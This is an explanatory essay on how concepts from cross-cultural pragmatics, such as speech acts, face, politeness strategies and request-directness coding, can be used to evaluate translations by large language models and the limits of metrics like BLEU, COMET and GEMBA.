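# Using cross-cultural pragmatics to evaluate translation by large language models

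## What a literal translation can lose

Cross-cultural pragmatics compares how speakers of different languages ask for help, turn down an invitation, apologise or show respect. A translation can keep every fact in a message and still make a polite request sound like an order, or a friendly refusal sound like a snub. Researchers now use the field's concepts to evaluate translations by large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

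LLM translations are good by most ordinary standards. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual contest between translation systems, and in 2025 most of the 36 competing teams used LLMs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that the human translations reached the top-ranked group in only six of 15 language pairs. The systems still had trouble with non-standard input, specialist terms and grammatical gender.

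### What an utterance does

Pragmatic meaning is what an utterance does and implies in its situation, beyond what its words literally say. Someone who answers "Coffee at four?" with "I have a class" is literally describing their schedule, but anyone who knows the situation will understand that they are also declining the invitation.

Turning down an invitation is a speech act, an action done by speaking. Requesting, apologising, thanking and promising are others. The modern use of the term goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that a person who says "I resign" is resigning, not describing a resignation. Most speech acts are less explicit, and the hearer has to work out the utterance's illocutionary force, which is the speech act it counts as. "Can you close the window?" has the grammar of a question about ability, but it is usually a request, and a hearer who says "yes"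 without closing the window has either misunderstood or is joking. "It's cold in here" may also be a request, or only a remark about the temperature.

An utterance's force is separate from its effect, so a request is still a request when the hearer ignores it. It is fair to judge a translation by whether a reader would recognise the request and find it about as polite as the original, but not by whether the hearer closes the window.

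### What the field compares

House and Kádár open *Cross-Cultural Pragmatics* with two requests, the English "Can you open the window?" and the Chinese *Bang wo dakai chuanghu*, literally "Help me open the window". English speakers prefer the modal verb *can*, while Chinese speakers may use an imperative for the same purpose. Someone who knew only the grammar might think the Chinese speaker was giving an order.

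The comparison holds only if both sentences are conventional ways of making the same request, and House and Kádár stress the need to establish this. They want comparable collections of texts in each language, counts of how often a form occurs as well as close reading, and native speakers' views to check the judgment of an analyst who may be an outsider to one of the languages.

They also restrict the field's vocabulary, trying to avoid "values", "identity" and "ideology" and preferring "linguaculture", meaning culture as it shows in patterns of language use. Cross-cultural psychologists such as Geert Hofstede and Shalom Schwartz study values directly, for example how far people accept differences in power. A translator can't choose a verb form from a finding like that. McConachy and Spencer-Oatey, in *Cross-cultural and Intercultural Pragmatics*, are more favourable to research on values,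 but they concede that the link between pragmatic norms and culture needs more work, that "culture" often stands in for nationality, and that attitudes to power vary substantially between individuals and situations within one culture. The narrower approach seems better for testing translations, because an evaluator can check a translated request against the way people actually make requests but has no comparable way to check it against a national character.

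Knowing facts about a culture is different from knowing its conventions. A translator who has never heard of Thanksgiving will make factual mistakes. House and Kádár use "culture" to mean a community's way of life, including its habits and conventions, rather than its heritage of literature and art. A system could answer every question in a quiz on Japanese festivals and still write a rude email in Japanese.

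### Thomas's two kinds of failure

The linguist Jenny Thomas gave the standard account of these mishaps in a 1983 article on what she called pragmatic failure, which she defined as "the inability to understand what is meant by what is said" (quoted in Shleykina, 2021). The idea is now most familiar from research on second-language learners, but Thomas's division of the failures into two types also applies to translation.

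In a pragmalinguistic failure, a form carries a different force in the other language. For example, the Chinese window request translates literally as "Help me open the window". In English, this imperative sounds like an order, unless the speaker is struggling with a stuck window, in which case it sounds like a request for a second person to help. "Can you open the window?" fixes this, because only the wording was wrong.

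In a sociopragmatic failure, the two sides disagree about what the situation calls for, such as who may ask whom for what, or whether a favour is large enough to need an apology. McConachy and Spencer-Oatey give the example of a teacher, who can set homework without giving a reason but may seem unreasonable in expecting students to pick up items from the library. How unreasonable this seems depends on how people understand a teacher's role. Suppose a teacher who considers the errand normal sends a courteous one-line request, and a system translates it equally courteously for a student who considers the errand improper. The student correctly understands the translation as a polite request, but takes offence at being asked at all. A translator could add a reason or an apology, but the teacher wrote neither.

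When a translated message seems abrupt, the reader can't always tell why. The verb form may be harsher in the new language, or the writer may have seen nothing in the situation that needed softening. An evaluator can investigate the verb form by comparing usage in the two languages. Differences in what people expect of a role are harder to identify, and McConachy and Spencer-Oatey report that there is surprisingly little systematic research on how culture shapes these expectations.

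Thomas also observed that listeners attribute a grammatical mistake to a poor command of the language, but tend to take a pragmatic mistake as a sign of bad manners. Fluent machine translation probably makes this worse, because flawless grammar gives the reader no reason to suspect that the rudeness came from the software.

### A request to a senior colleague

Take a constructed example. A junior employee writes to a senior colleague:

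> Could you send me the figures by Friday?

The literal content is just some figures, a sender, a recipient and a deadline. The message is phrased as a question but is meant as a request. It also affects the senior colleague's face, the public self-image a person claims, because a junior is setting the deadline, though nothing in the wording indicates who outranks whom.

To translate a text with an LLM, a user writes an instruction and pastes in the text. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers of the WMT25 translation contest prompted the models they ran themselves. They gave each model an instruction with no worked examples (a "zero-shot" prompt) and asked it to translate the whole document at once. If the model returned the wrong number of paragraphs or exceeded its length limit, they had it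 translate one paragraph at a time. Contest entries can be more elaborate. For the 2026 contest, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, prompted an LLM for a series of refined candidates, then had LLMs compare the candidates in pairs and vote for the best.

An office worker writing to someone more senior may tell the model only "Translate this into Japanese". Neither that instruction nor the sentence to be translated shows the difference in rank. Unless an email thread or a signature reveals it, the translation will express whatever relationship the model's training makes likely.

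### What the common scores measure

Developers rarely have time to ask people about every output, so they rely on automatic scores. BLEU, which dates from 2002, rests on the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. As Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, define it, a program takes every sequence of one, two, three and four words in the machine's output and finds the proportion that also occur in a human reference translation. It caps repetitions, so that an output consisting of "the" seven times gains little. It then combines the four proportions, p₁ to p₄, and applies a penalty BP for output that is too short:

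BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the reference length and c is the output length.

The constructed example, with the direction reversed, shows how this scoring can rank a bare order above a polite request. Suppose that a Japanese email has "Could you send me the figures by Friday?" as its reference translation in English. One system produces "Send me the figures by Friday." All six words and every longer sequence occur in the reference, so the four proportions are all 1. The reference has eight words, so the penalty is e^(1 − 8/6) and the score is about 0.72. Another system produces "Would it be possible to get the figures from you by Friday?" Five of its twelve words and two of its eleven pairs match the reference, but no sequence of three does, so its score is 0.

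Papineni and colleagues intend BLEU to be averaged over a whole test set, and they warn that scores on single sentences will often differ from human judgement. Averaging cancels out accidents of phrasing that affect all systems alike, but it does not help with a system that regularly drops "could you". BLEU lowers that system's score slightly each time because the output is shorter, but does not penalise the loss of politeness.

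*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) replaces word matching with a trained model. A multilingual network converts the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers that represent their content. A smaller network takes in those numbers, along with products and differences between them, and outputs a score. Training brings the scores as close as possible to those that human raters gave. A polite paraphrase therefore no longer fails just because it shares few words with the reference. *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) predicts the rating from the source and the translation alone, without a human reference. Its training began with 657,000 rated translations from the WMT contests of 2017 to 2019.

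What these models measure therefore depends on what the raters were judging. Some of the training data comes from annotators using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for marking, classifying and weighting errors. The MQM data behind one of the first COMET models had "Style" as a main error type, so those ratings could reflect tone. But according to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024), the most abundant source is still direct assessment, in which a rater gives each translation a single overall score. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) notes that WMT's direct assessment has focused since 2017 on adequacy, meaning whether the translation conveys the source's content.

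The instructions to raters are short. Those in *MTQE.en-he* (2026), a work on English–Hebrew translation, ask for a score from 0 to 100 that reflects correct meaning and natural, grammatical language. They do not mention politeness or the relationship between writer and reader. On the scale from WMT's 2022 contest, which *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) reproduces, the top grade is "Perfect meaning and grammar", and its description also mentions the surrounding context. A careful rater could decide that a rude translation gets the meaning wrong or clashes with that context, but the instructions do not ask raters to consider this.

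GEMBA, which scores translations by prompting a language model, uses the same wording. In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) gave GPT models a source and a translation, with or without a reference, and asked for a score from 0 to 100. They modelled the prompt on the 2022 instructions to human raters, so 100 again means perfect meaning and grammar. The method worked very well for its purpose. With GPT-4, GEMBA agreed with human annotators about which of two systems was better in 89.8% of comparisons with a reference and 87.6% without one, compared with 83.9% for COMET and 70.8% for BLEU.

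GEMBA's scores are less useful for judging single messages. When GPT-4 scored translations without a reference, about 60% of its scores were exactly 95, so two versions of the Friday request that differed only in courtesy could easily both get 95. Results also depend on which model does the scoring. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) found that GEMBA with a strong model was the best of the automatic warning signs it tested on translations from Pali. Even so, in the author's hand-labelled set, the tenth of translations that GEMBA rated riskiest contained only 47.3% of the major errors.

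Combining scores protects only against flaws that the metrics do not share. For its preliminary ranking in August 2025, WMT averaged CometKiwi, two GEMBA-style judges and two other trained metrics for most language pairs. A system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair, but in November Kocmi and colleagues reported that human evaluators had placed it considerably lower. No one has shown that politeness played a part. Kocmi and colleagues had warned in August that some teams had tuned their systems to the metrics in use, and that trained metrics tend to agree with one another. Failure to account for who is writing to whom is probably a shared flaw, because most of the metrics derive from the same kind of rating. A translation of the Friday request could have the right figures, the right day, perfect grammar and the tone of a boss addressing a subordinate, and still fit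 the raters' description of a top score.

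## Face, face-threatening acts and politeness

A senior colleague may be annoyed to receive the Friday request in the tone of an order, even if it contains all the information they need. Linguists usually explain this annoyance with the concept of face, which the sociologist Erving Goffman brought into the study of conversation in a 1955 essay. In *Interaction Ritual*, Goffman (1967) defined face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" through the part others think he is playing in an encounter.

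Someone who chairs a meeting, for example, claims to be competent and in charge. The claim works only while the others accept it, so Goffman described face as "on loan" from society. The others usually accept it, sometimes out of sympathy and sometimes to avoid the hostility of a person who has lost face.

Goffman called the effort to maintain face "face-work". Much of it is avoidance. People avoid awkward topics, send go-betweens, or slightly modify a demand to protect the other person's self-respect. The "could you" in the Friday request is one such modification. When avoidance fails, there is a standard repair: someone points out the offence, the offender apologises or explains, the offended person accepts, and the offender thanks them. A bad translation can prevent the first step. A junior employee who can't read the Japanese version of their own email doesn't know that it was rude, and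 the senior colleague may never mention it.

Western travellers used to say that the Chinese told them only what they wanted to hear, and the Chinese found Westerners brusque. Goffman also suggested an explanation for this: Westerners were so blunt by Chinese standards that their listeners had to give up on a straight answer to cover for their bad manners. He thought that each society has its own repertoire of face-saving practices, but that all societies draw on one common set of possibilities.

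### Brown and Levinson's theory

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson tried to describe that common set. They published the core of their theory in 1978 and reissued it as a book, *Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987). In it they compared English with Tamil, from south India, and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. They found close parallels in how speakers of these unrelated languages word delicate messages, and concluded that the same principles underlie politeness everywhere.

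They split face into two wants. Positive face is the want to be approved of by others. Negative face is the want to be unimpeded by others, and "negative" here does not mean bad or rude. They also assume that speakers are rational and choose means that suit their ends. Here they draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate. If a speaker departs from the most efficient wording, the hearer assumes there is a reason. The efficient version of the junior employee's request would be "Send me the figures by Friday." The extra words in "Could you possibly send me the figures by Friday?" add no information about what is needed or when, so the hearer takes them as a sign of consideration.

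A face-threatening act puts someone's face at risk by its nature, however it is worded. Requests, orders and advice threaten the hearer's negative face because they try to direct what the hearer does. Criticism, complaints and disagreement threaten the hearer's positive face. Some acts mainly threaten the speaker's own face. Thanking acknowledges a debt, which limits the speaker's freedom, and apologising admits a fault, which damages the speaker's claim to approval. One utterance can threaten face in several ways. For example, a complaint that asks for a refund both criticises the hearer and makes a demand on them.

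The speaker then has to decide how to go about it. A teaching handout, the University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009), reproduces Brown and Levinson's options as a tree. The speaker either does the act or doesn't. An act can be on record, so that the intention is clear, or off record, so that nobody can hold the speaker to it. If it is on record, the speaker can do it baldly or add "redress", meaning wording that counteracts the damage, and the redress can address either positive or negative face. This gives five strategies, here with constructed versions of the Friday request:

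| Strategy | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | Says it in the most direct way | Send me the figures by Friday. |
| Positive politeness | Appeals to friendship, approval or a shared goal | We're nearly there with this report! Send me your figures by Friday and I'll do the charts. |
| Negative politeness | Shows reluctance to impose | I'm sorry to trouble you, but could you possibly send me the figures by Friday? |
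| Off record | Hints | The report is due on Friday, and I don't have the figures yet. |
| Not doing the act | Keeps quiet | (The junior employee looks for the figures elsewhere.) |

The strategies run from the least to the most cautious. Brown and Levinson divide the middle three into 15 kinds of positive politeness, ten of negative politeness and 15 ways of going off record. The original request, "Could you send me the figures by Friday?", is a mild case of negative politeness.

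More caution isn't always better. A hint may go unnoticed, and an elaborate apology for a tiny favour suggests that the favour is bigger than it looks. A speaker who keeps quiet never makes the request. In eLanguages' *Social interaction and face*, an exercise about a traveller with no money for the bus, the person who keeps quiet has to walk home. The bald strategy isn't necessarily rude, either. People use it for warnings ("Watch out!"), for tasks that need speed, and for things that benefit the hearer ("Come in").

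### Weighing the threat

Brown and Levinson relate the choice of strategy to the weight of the threat, W:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and R is how serious an imposition the act is in the given culture. The greater the threat, the more cautious the speaker's strategy should be.

Goffman had already made the point that power matters, quoting a cynical British civil servant. The civil servant explained that when the public interest requires someone's removal, nobody has to consider a junior clerk's feelings, but the feelings of a Permanent Secretary, the most senior official in a department, are a main factor in the decision.

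Brown and Levinson assume that each of the three values could run from 1 to some small number, but they give no procedure for deciding that a given boss counts as a 4, and no cut-off points at which a speaker switches from one strategy to the next. All the numbers in the following example are therefore invented.

Suppose that D, P and R each range from 1 to 5, so that their sum, W, ranges from 3 to 15. Suppose also that people speak baldly when W is 3 or 4, use positive politeness at 5 or 6, negative politeness from 7 to 9 and hints from 10 to 12, and say nothing at 13 or above. In culture A, the junior and senior colleague know each other fairly well (D = 2), the difference in rank is moderate (P = 3) and asking for figures is routine (R = 2). W is 7, which calls for light negative politeness, such as "Could you send me the figures by Friday?" In culture B, the two know each other equally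 well (D = 2), but rank matters much more (P = 5) and setting a deadline for a superior is a serious matter (R = 4). W is 11, so the preferred strategy is a hint.

So a translation from A into B that keeps "could you" is more forward than the writer intended. The translator has a reason to soften it, but a hint might lose the request altogether, and a more apologetic form of negative politeness may be safer. Conversely, a reader in A might not recognize a literal translation of a hint from B as a request.

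Even if one accepts the numbers, the formula is more useful as a list of factors to consider than as a calculation. Asking a sister to lend her car might score D = 1, P = 1 and R = 5. The total is again 7, but few people would word that request like the one to the senior colleague. There is also no reason to weight the three values equally in every culture. Bergman and Kasper (1991), in *The Interlanguage of Apologizing*, note that both the values of such social factors and the weight people give them vary across cultures. One could write this as W = aD + bP + cR, with a different a, b and c for each culture, but with that many adjustable numbers, the formula could fit almost any result after the event.

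Readers see only the wording and must infer from it things like how close the writer feels to them or how large a favour is. Brown and Levinson describe how speakers exploit this. Speakers can use a chatty tone with a near-stranger to claim a closeness that doesn't exist yet, or casual phrasing to present a large favour as a small one. When a system changes the politeness strategy in translation, the recipient may draw similar conclusions that the writer never intended. For example, an overly formal translation of a friendly note could suggest that the writer wants more distance.

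### Compliments, thanks and modesty

Compliments don't fit the theory well. Brown and Levinson class them, like requests, as threats to the hearer's negative face, because admiring what somebody has can put pressure on them to guard it or give it away. If this threat were the main consideration, people would soften compliments as they soften requests. Bergman and Kasper point out that speakers usually strengthen compliments instead, as they do thanks and apologies ("I'm terribly sorry"). Bergman and Kasper ask for a less "paranoid" theory, repeating an earlier critic's charge that Brown and Levinson see threats everywhere.

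People often reject or dodge compliments, which suggests that receiving one can be uncomfortable. Bergman and Kasper accept this as some support for Brown and Levinson's theory. But in the communities researchers had studied by then, strengthened and accepted compliments were more common. Bergman and Kasper prefer the linguist Willis Edmondson's principle that speakers should support the hearer's interests and suppress their own. This explains why a speaker tones down a complaint, which hurts the hearer, and strengthens an apology, which hurts only the speaker.

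An evaluator who looks only for softening would get such cases wrong. For example, a system that translates "Thank you so much, you saved me" as a plain "Thank you" tones the message down without making it more considerate.

In 1983, the linguist Geoffrey Leech proposed six maxims that polite speakers follow. They limit the burden on others (tact) and the benefit to themselves (generosity), praise others (approbation) but not themselves (modesty), look for agreement, and show sympathy. Modesty is the most useful addition for translation. A Chinese speaker who receives a compliment may reply *nali nali*, literally "where, where?", which politely denies that there is anything to praise. The speaker lowers their own standing without having imposed on anyone, which is hard to explain with a theory about repairing threats to face. In 1990, Gu Yueguo turned modesty into a separate self-denigration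 maxim for Chinese and added another maxim for how to address people.

This is also the weakness of the approach. Brown and Levinson objected that if theorists may invent a maxim for every regularity in language use, they will have infinitely many. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, takes Gu's additions as evidence that the list is open-ended, but considers maxims perhaps the most suitable approach for comparing cultures. The long list isn't much of a drawback for an evaluator. The modesty maxim at least shows what to look for in a reply to a compliment, and a translator who knows it can write "That's very kind of you" instead of "Where, where?".

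### Objections from Japanese and Chinese

In Brown and Levinson's theory, a speaker weighs up a threat to face and picks a strategy. In the late 1980s, Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide argued that this describes polite Japanese poorly. Matsumoto held that Japanese speakers are concerned less with protecting a personal territory than with acknowledging their position in relation to others. One of her examples was the sentence "Today is Saturday", which threatens nobody's face. A Japanese speaker still has to choose a verb ending that suits the person they are talking to, because no ending is neutral.

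Ide uses the term *wakimae*, usually translated as "discernment", for showing, in words and behaviour, that one knows one's place or role in a situation according to social convention. Ide contrasts this with "volition", where speakers actively choose from a range of options. Discernment is obligatory, so a speaker who ignores it breaks a rule, whatever their aim.

The evidence includes a 1986 study by Beverly Hill, Ide and others, which McConachy and Spencer-Oatey describe. The researchers asked Japanese and American participants which phrases they could use to borrow a pen from various people. In both groups, the choice of phrase depended on the other person's role. But the Americans considered many phrases suitable for a wide range of people, while the Japanese tied phrases much more closely to particular relationships. Hill and colleagues concluded that discernment and volition operate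 in both languages, but that discernment accounts for more of the choices in Japanese.

This result affects how strictly evaluators should mark a translation. In English, several wordings of a request to the same boss can be acceptable. Japanese allows fewer, so an evaluator who knows who is writing to whom can more easily judge a given form wrong.

Brown and Levinson hold that offers and invitations threaten the hearer's negative face, because they pressure the hearer to accept and perhaps to owe something in return. Gu objected that offers and invitations do not usually threaten negative face in Chinese. A host who keeps insisting after the guest has declined is being sincere and warm, and the guest understands this. The same insistence can sound pushy when translated literally into English.

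Brown and Levinson can answer some of these objections. They claim only that the bare notion of face is universal and expect each society to elaborate it in its own way, and their formula already lets cultures rank impositions differently. On this view, a Chinese invitation has a low R. That seems fair, but if R can fall to zero, it is unclear in what sense an invitation is inherently face-threatening. A defender could likewise argue that P is so high in Japanese that speakers always have to be careful. That works for requests, but the formula covers only face-threatening acts, so it doesn't apply to "Today is Saturday".

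The division between volition and discernment has critics too. McConachy and Spencer-Oatey report that Barbara Pizziconi faulted it for polarising politeness systems, and that Dániel Kádár and Sara Mills thought it led to stereotyping. The pen study itself supports a difference of degree. The objection from Japanese looks strong for obligatory forms but weaker for the rest of a request, because a Japanese employee who gets the verb ending right still has to decide whether to apologise, give a reason or leave the other person a way out.

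### Whether politeness is in the words

Locher and Watts (2005), in *Politeness theory and relational work*, argue that no linguistic expression is polite in itself. If they are right, a program cannot measure politeness by counting instances of "could" and "please". They belong to a group of "discursive" critics, who study how people in an interaction judge each other's behaviour. Another member, Gino Eelen, developed the distinction between first-order politeness, which is what ordinary speakers call polite, and second-order politeness, which is what a theorist defines as polite. According to Locher and Watts, Brown and Levinson's theory is really a theory of how people soften face-threatening acts, and people see much of that softening as normal rather than polite.

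Locher and Watts illustrate this with requests for a pen. Some theories would rank "Could you lend me your pen?" as more polite than "Lend me your pen", but a married couple might use either and notice no difference. "Oi! Pen!" looks rude out of context, but can be good-humoured banter between friends. A request that begins "I wonder whether you would be so very kind" often sounds ironic or excessive. They therefore distinguish four kinds of behaviour: impolite, merely appropriate, polite and over-polite. They see no objective boundaries between these, and expect people to disagree even about the same utterance in the same context.

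They also hypothesize that people react to over-politeness much as they do to rudeness. If so, a scoring method that gives more points for more politeness will reward some bad translations. For example, a system that expands "Oi! Pen!" into a full courteous sentence would score higher even though the joke is lost. It seems better to ask whether a translation suits the situation than how polite it is.

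Locher and Watts think asking people for such ratings is also a mistake, because the question makes them judge consciously on a scale that they may not have had in mind during the conversation. They instead interpret conversations they took part in themselves. In one, recorded in Watts's family, a woman worries about the small pension her husband can expect. She never mentions emigrating to Australia, but everyone present knows that she wants him to consider it. A transcript of her words alone would not reveal this aim.

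The example is convincing, but the method would be hard to use on hundreds of translated emails, and an analyst who was in the room has biases too. Someone has to judge whether a translation is acceptable. The objection to ratings is a good reason to describe the situation fully to the raters and report how much they disagree, but a weaker reason to stop using ratings.

Locher and Watts themselves accept that Brown and Levinson's strategies remain usable as a list of things people may do when managing a relationship. Grainger keeps more of the theory in *We're Not In A Club Now*, which takes a "neo-Brown and Levinson" approach but notes general agreement that the original model handles context poorly and treats communication as static. Brown (2017), in *Politeness and impoliteness*, describes the field's move towards treating politeness as something people negotiate in interaction. The static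 view is probably less of a problem for a single email than for a conversation, because the writer can't adjust the email partway through in response to the reader's reaction.

### Building test items from the theory

A test of translated politeness should include acts that speakers normally soften, such as requests, refusals, complaints and disagreement. It should also include thanks, apologies and compliments, which a translation usually makes worse by weakening. For Chinese, it should add invitations and replies to compliments because of Gu's objections. The evaluator should label each act by its function, since the other language may perform it with a formula normally used for a different act. Bergman and Kasper cite Florian Coulmas's observation that a Japanese speaker who receives a gift may say *sumimasen*, an apology, where speakers of many Western languages would express thanks.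 *Sumimasen* can therefore be a good translation of "thank you" in this context, and an annotator should not mark it as an error.

Bergman and Kasper's study of apologies shows how to vary the social situation. They wrote 20 short scenarios, four of which concern a forgotten message at an office. In two, a junior colleague forgets to pass on a message to a senior one, and in the other two the senior colleague forgets. Each pair has one private message and one about important business. An evaluator could vary the Friday request in the same way, by swapping the ranks and then replacing the figures with something more burdensome. If a system's Japanese doesn't change when the ranks do, the system isn't adjusting for P.

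The record for a test item should have separate entries for distance, power and imposition. McConachy and Spencer-Oatey note that people can interpret the power and distance in the same role relationship differently, so a label such as "teacher and student" is not enough. Bergman and Kasper asked 30 American and 30 Thai students to rate the study's scenarios on five-point scales for distance, dominance, the severity of the offence, the obligation to apologise, the likelihood that the other person would accept the apology, and the offender's loss of face. The groups were small, and the Thai students answered in English with difficult words explained in Thai, so their ratings may differ slightly from those they would have given in their own language.

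The same procedure would help to distinguish Thomas's two kinds of pragmatic failure. Before seeing any translation, speakers of the source and target languages could rate the situation, each in their own language. If they agree about the rank difference and the size of the favour, but target readers still find the translation rude, the wording is probably the cause. If they disagree about the size of the favour, even a well-worded request may cause offence.

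An evaluator cannot determine any of these ratings from the sentence alone. Without them, the evaluator can check that the Japanese version of the Friday request is still a request, but has no basis for deciding whether it is polite enough.

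## Directness and the coding of speech acts

After recording the rank, distance and size of favour behind a message, an evaluator still needs a way to describe its wording. Labels like "polite" and "abrupt" are too vague, because two annotators may use them differently even within one language. The usual tool comes from the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, in which linguists collected requests and apologies in several languages and coded them with the same categories. Shoshana Blum-Kulka and Elite Olshtain presented the project in 1984, and Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper published its results as a book in 1989. House and Kádár credit it with the first systematic method for comparing how speakers of different languages perform speech acts.

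### The discourse completion task

To get many people to make the same request in different languages, the researchers used a discourse completion task, a questionnaire that describes a situation and gives a short dialogue with a line missing. In one item, a student has guests coming for dinner, but his room-mate has left the kitchen in a mess after a party. Participants write the student's line. In the printed reply, the room-mate agrees to clean up, so participants can tell that the missing line must be a request.

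The 1984 version had eight items for requests and eight for apologies. The items varied in how well the two people knew each other and which of them had higher status. The languages and varieties were Australian, American and British English, Canadian French, Danish, German, Hebrew and Russian. The plan was to recruit 400 university students for each, half native speakers and half learners. The 1989 book added Argentinian Spanish and left out Russian. Every language in the book except Hebrew was Germanic or Romance, and none has anything like the polite verb endings of Japanese, so anyone who applies the categories to Japanese has to add to them.

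### The parts of a request

Coders start by dividing a message into parts. The Friday request is a single sentence, so a longer constructed version shows the parts better:

> Ms Mori, I know you're busy with the audit, but could you possibly send me the figures by Friday? I need them for the report. A rough version would be fine.

"Ms Mori" is an alerter, which gets the hearer's attention. The head act is the smallest part that could make the request by itself, here "could you possibly send me the figures by Friday?" The remaining parts are supportive moves, which affect how the hearer takes the request. "I know you're busy with the audit" is a disarmer, because it raises a likely objection before the hearer can. "I need them for the report" is a grounder, because it gives a reason. "A rough version would be fine" is an imposition minimiser, because it makes the favour smaller. A writer can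 also ask for a commitment in advance ("Could you do me a favour?") or promise something in return. Some supportive moves, such as threats and insults, make a request harsher.

Coders also look for modification inside the head act. Downgraders soften it, as with "could" instead of "can", "possibly", "please", or an opening such as "I was wondering if". Upgraders, such as "right now" or a swear word, make it more forceful. The deadline "by Friday" is neither, because it is part of what the writer wants. A request's mitigation consists of its downgraders and its softening supportive moves.

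A translation can lose either kind of mitigation, but a missing disarmer is easier to spot. Dropping it removes a whole clause about the audit, which an ordinary check of the content should catch. The same check may miss a dropped "possibly", because every fact is still there. Dropping the word may not even matter, since the translation may convey the same softness through a verb form.

### Nine steps from demand to hint

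Directness is how openly the wording states the speaker's intention. Coders judge it from the head act alone. The project's scale has nine steps, shown here with constructed examples:

| Step | Strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mood derivable: the grammar marks a request, usually with an imperative | Send me the figures. |
| 2 | Explicit performative: the speaker names the act | I'm asking you to send me the figures. |
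| 3 | Hedged performative: the speaker names the act but softens the naming | I'd like to ask you to send me the figures. |
| 4 | Obligation statement | You'll have to send me the figures. |
| 5 | Want statement | I'd like you to send me the figures. |
| 6 | Suggestory formula | How about sending me the figures? |
| 7 | Query preparatory: the speaker asks about a condition for the request, such as ability or willingness | Could you send me the figures? |
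| 8 | Strong hint: the speaker mentions part of what they want | I still don't have the figures. |
| 9 | Mild hint: the speaker mentions none of it | The report is due on Friday. |

Belza's *A questionnaire based comparative study* groups the steps into three levels. Steps 1 to 5 are direct, steps 6 and 7 are conventionally indirect, and the hints are non-conventionally indirect.

Drawing on work by the psychologist Herbert Clark, Ruytenbeek's *Indirectness* distinguishes two senses of "conventionally", one concerning the means of making a request and the other its exact form. Asking about someone's ability is a recognised means. "Can you pass the salt?" and "Are you able to pass the salt?" both do this, but the second is a less idiomatic way to request the salt. A literal translation can therefore keep the means and lose the idiomatic form. If the everyday request in some language corresponds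 word for word to "Are you able to send me the figures?", the English version should still begin with "Can you" or "Could you", because the literal version might sound like a doubt about a colleague's competence.

Here is the Friday request with a full set of codes, between a blunter version and a more hinting one:

| | Blunter | Original | More hinting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Send me the figures by Friday. I need them for the report. | Could you send me the figures by Friday? | The report is due on Friday, and I don't have the figures yet. |
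| Alerter | None | None | None |
| Head act | Send me the figures by Friday | The whole sentence | I don't have the figures yet |
| Strategy | Mood derivable (1) | Query preparatory (7) | Strong hint (8) |
| Perspective | Hearer (an understood "you") | Hearer ("you") | Speaker ("I") |
| Downgraders | None | "Could" instead of "can" | None |
| Upgraders | None | None | None |
| Supportive moves | Grounder | None | Grounder |

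Perspective records whose part in the event the wording emphasises. "Could I have the figures by Friday?" is also at step 7, but the speaker avoids telling the colleague what to do.

The blunter version has a supportive move that the original lacks, so a coder who recorded only the directness step would miss its one attempt at mitigation. The hint is harder to code. "I don't have the figures yet" is the head act only because nothing else in the message makes the request. If the writer added "Could you send them?", the same words would become a grounder. Two careful coders could also disagree about whether the hint is a request, and would need to know the situation to decide.

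An evaluator can use the codes to say exactly what a translation changed, but a change of step isn't necessarily a mistake. The Chinese window request, "Help me open the window", is an imperative (step 1), while its natural English translation, "Can you open the window?", is at step 7. A program that penalised translations for moving along the scale would mark this one down heavily and give full marks to the literal translation, which sounds like an order in English. It is better to compare a translation with what speakers of the target language usually write in the same situation, using collected requests as the baseline.

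### Indirect requests and polite requests

Geoffrey Leech argued in 1983 that more indirect wording tends to be more polite, because it gives the hearer more choice and has a weaker, more tentative force. On that view, the nine steps would also roughly measure politeness, and the hint about the report should be the most polite of the three versions.

In *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* (1987), Blum-Kulka tested whether speakers of Hebrew and English consider more indirect requests more polite. Participants read a description of a situation and rated possible requests relative to one another, for directness and for politeness. In both languages, they rated hints the most indirect but conventionally indirect requests the most polite. They considered direct requests impolite.

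The directness ratings explain part of this. On a scale where low numbers mean direct, conventionally indirect requests averaged 3.0 in Hebrew and 2.7 in English, while hints averaged 7.1 and 6.4. People who know the situation evidently find "Could you send me the figures?" almost as clear as an order. Blum-Kulka concludes that the most polite request is one that appears indirect without making the hearer work to interpret it. A hint avoids an open demand, but the hearer has to figure out what the speaker wants.

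Two other experiments support the idea that convention shortens this work. In Clark's experiment, people who heard "can you tell me" were more likely simply to give the information than people who heard "are you able to tell me". Blum-Kulka asked people to interpret sentences without any context. Half of them thought "can you open the window" could be either a question or a request, but everyone took it as a request when it included "please". An evaluator who treats "please" only as a politeness marker would miss that it also identifies the sentence as a request. If a system leaves it out of a short message with little context, the translation may have a less certain illocutionary force as well as a less polite tone.

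English-speaking Americans rated hints as more polite than Hebrew-speaking Israelis did. Blum-Kulka connects this with the value that Hebrew speakers attach to sincerity and to *dugri*, or straight, talk. Cultures may simply differ in how much clarity matters to politeness, or clarity may be part of politeness everywhere, because making someone guess is itself an imposition. Blum-Kulka leaves the question open until researchers know more about why people avoid indirectness. Evaluators can use the ratings under either explanation, since a translator who turns a mild English request into a hint to make it more polite may make it less polite in Hebrew.

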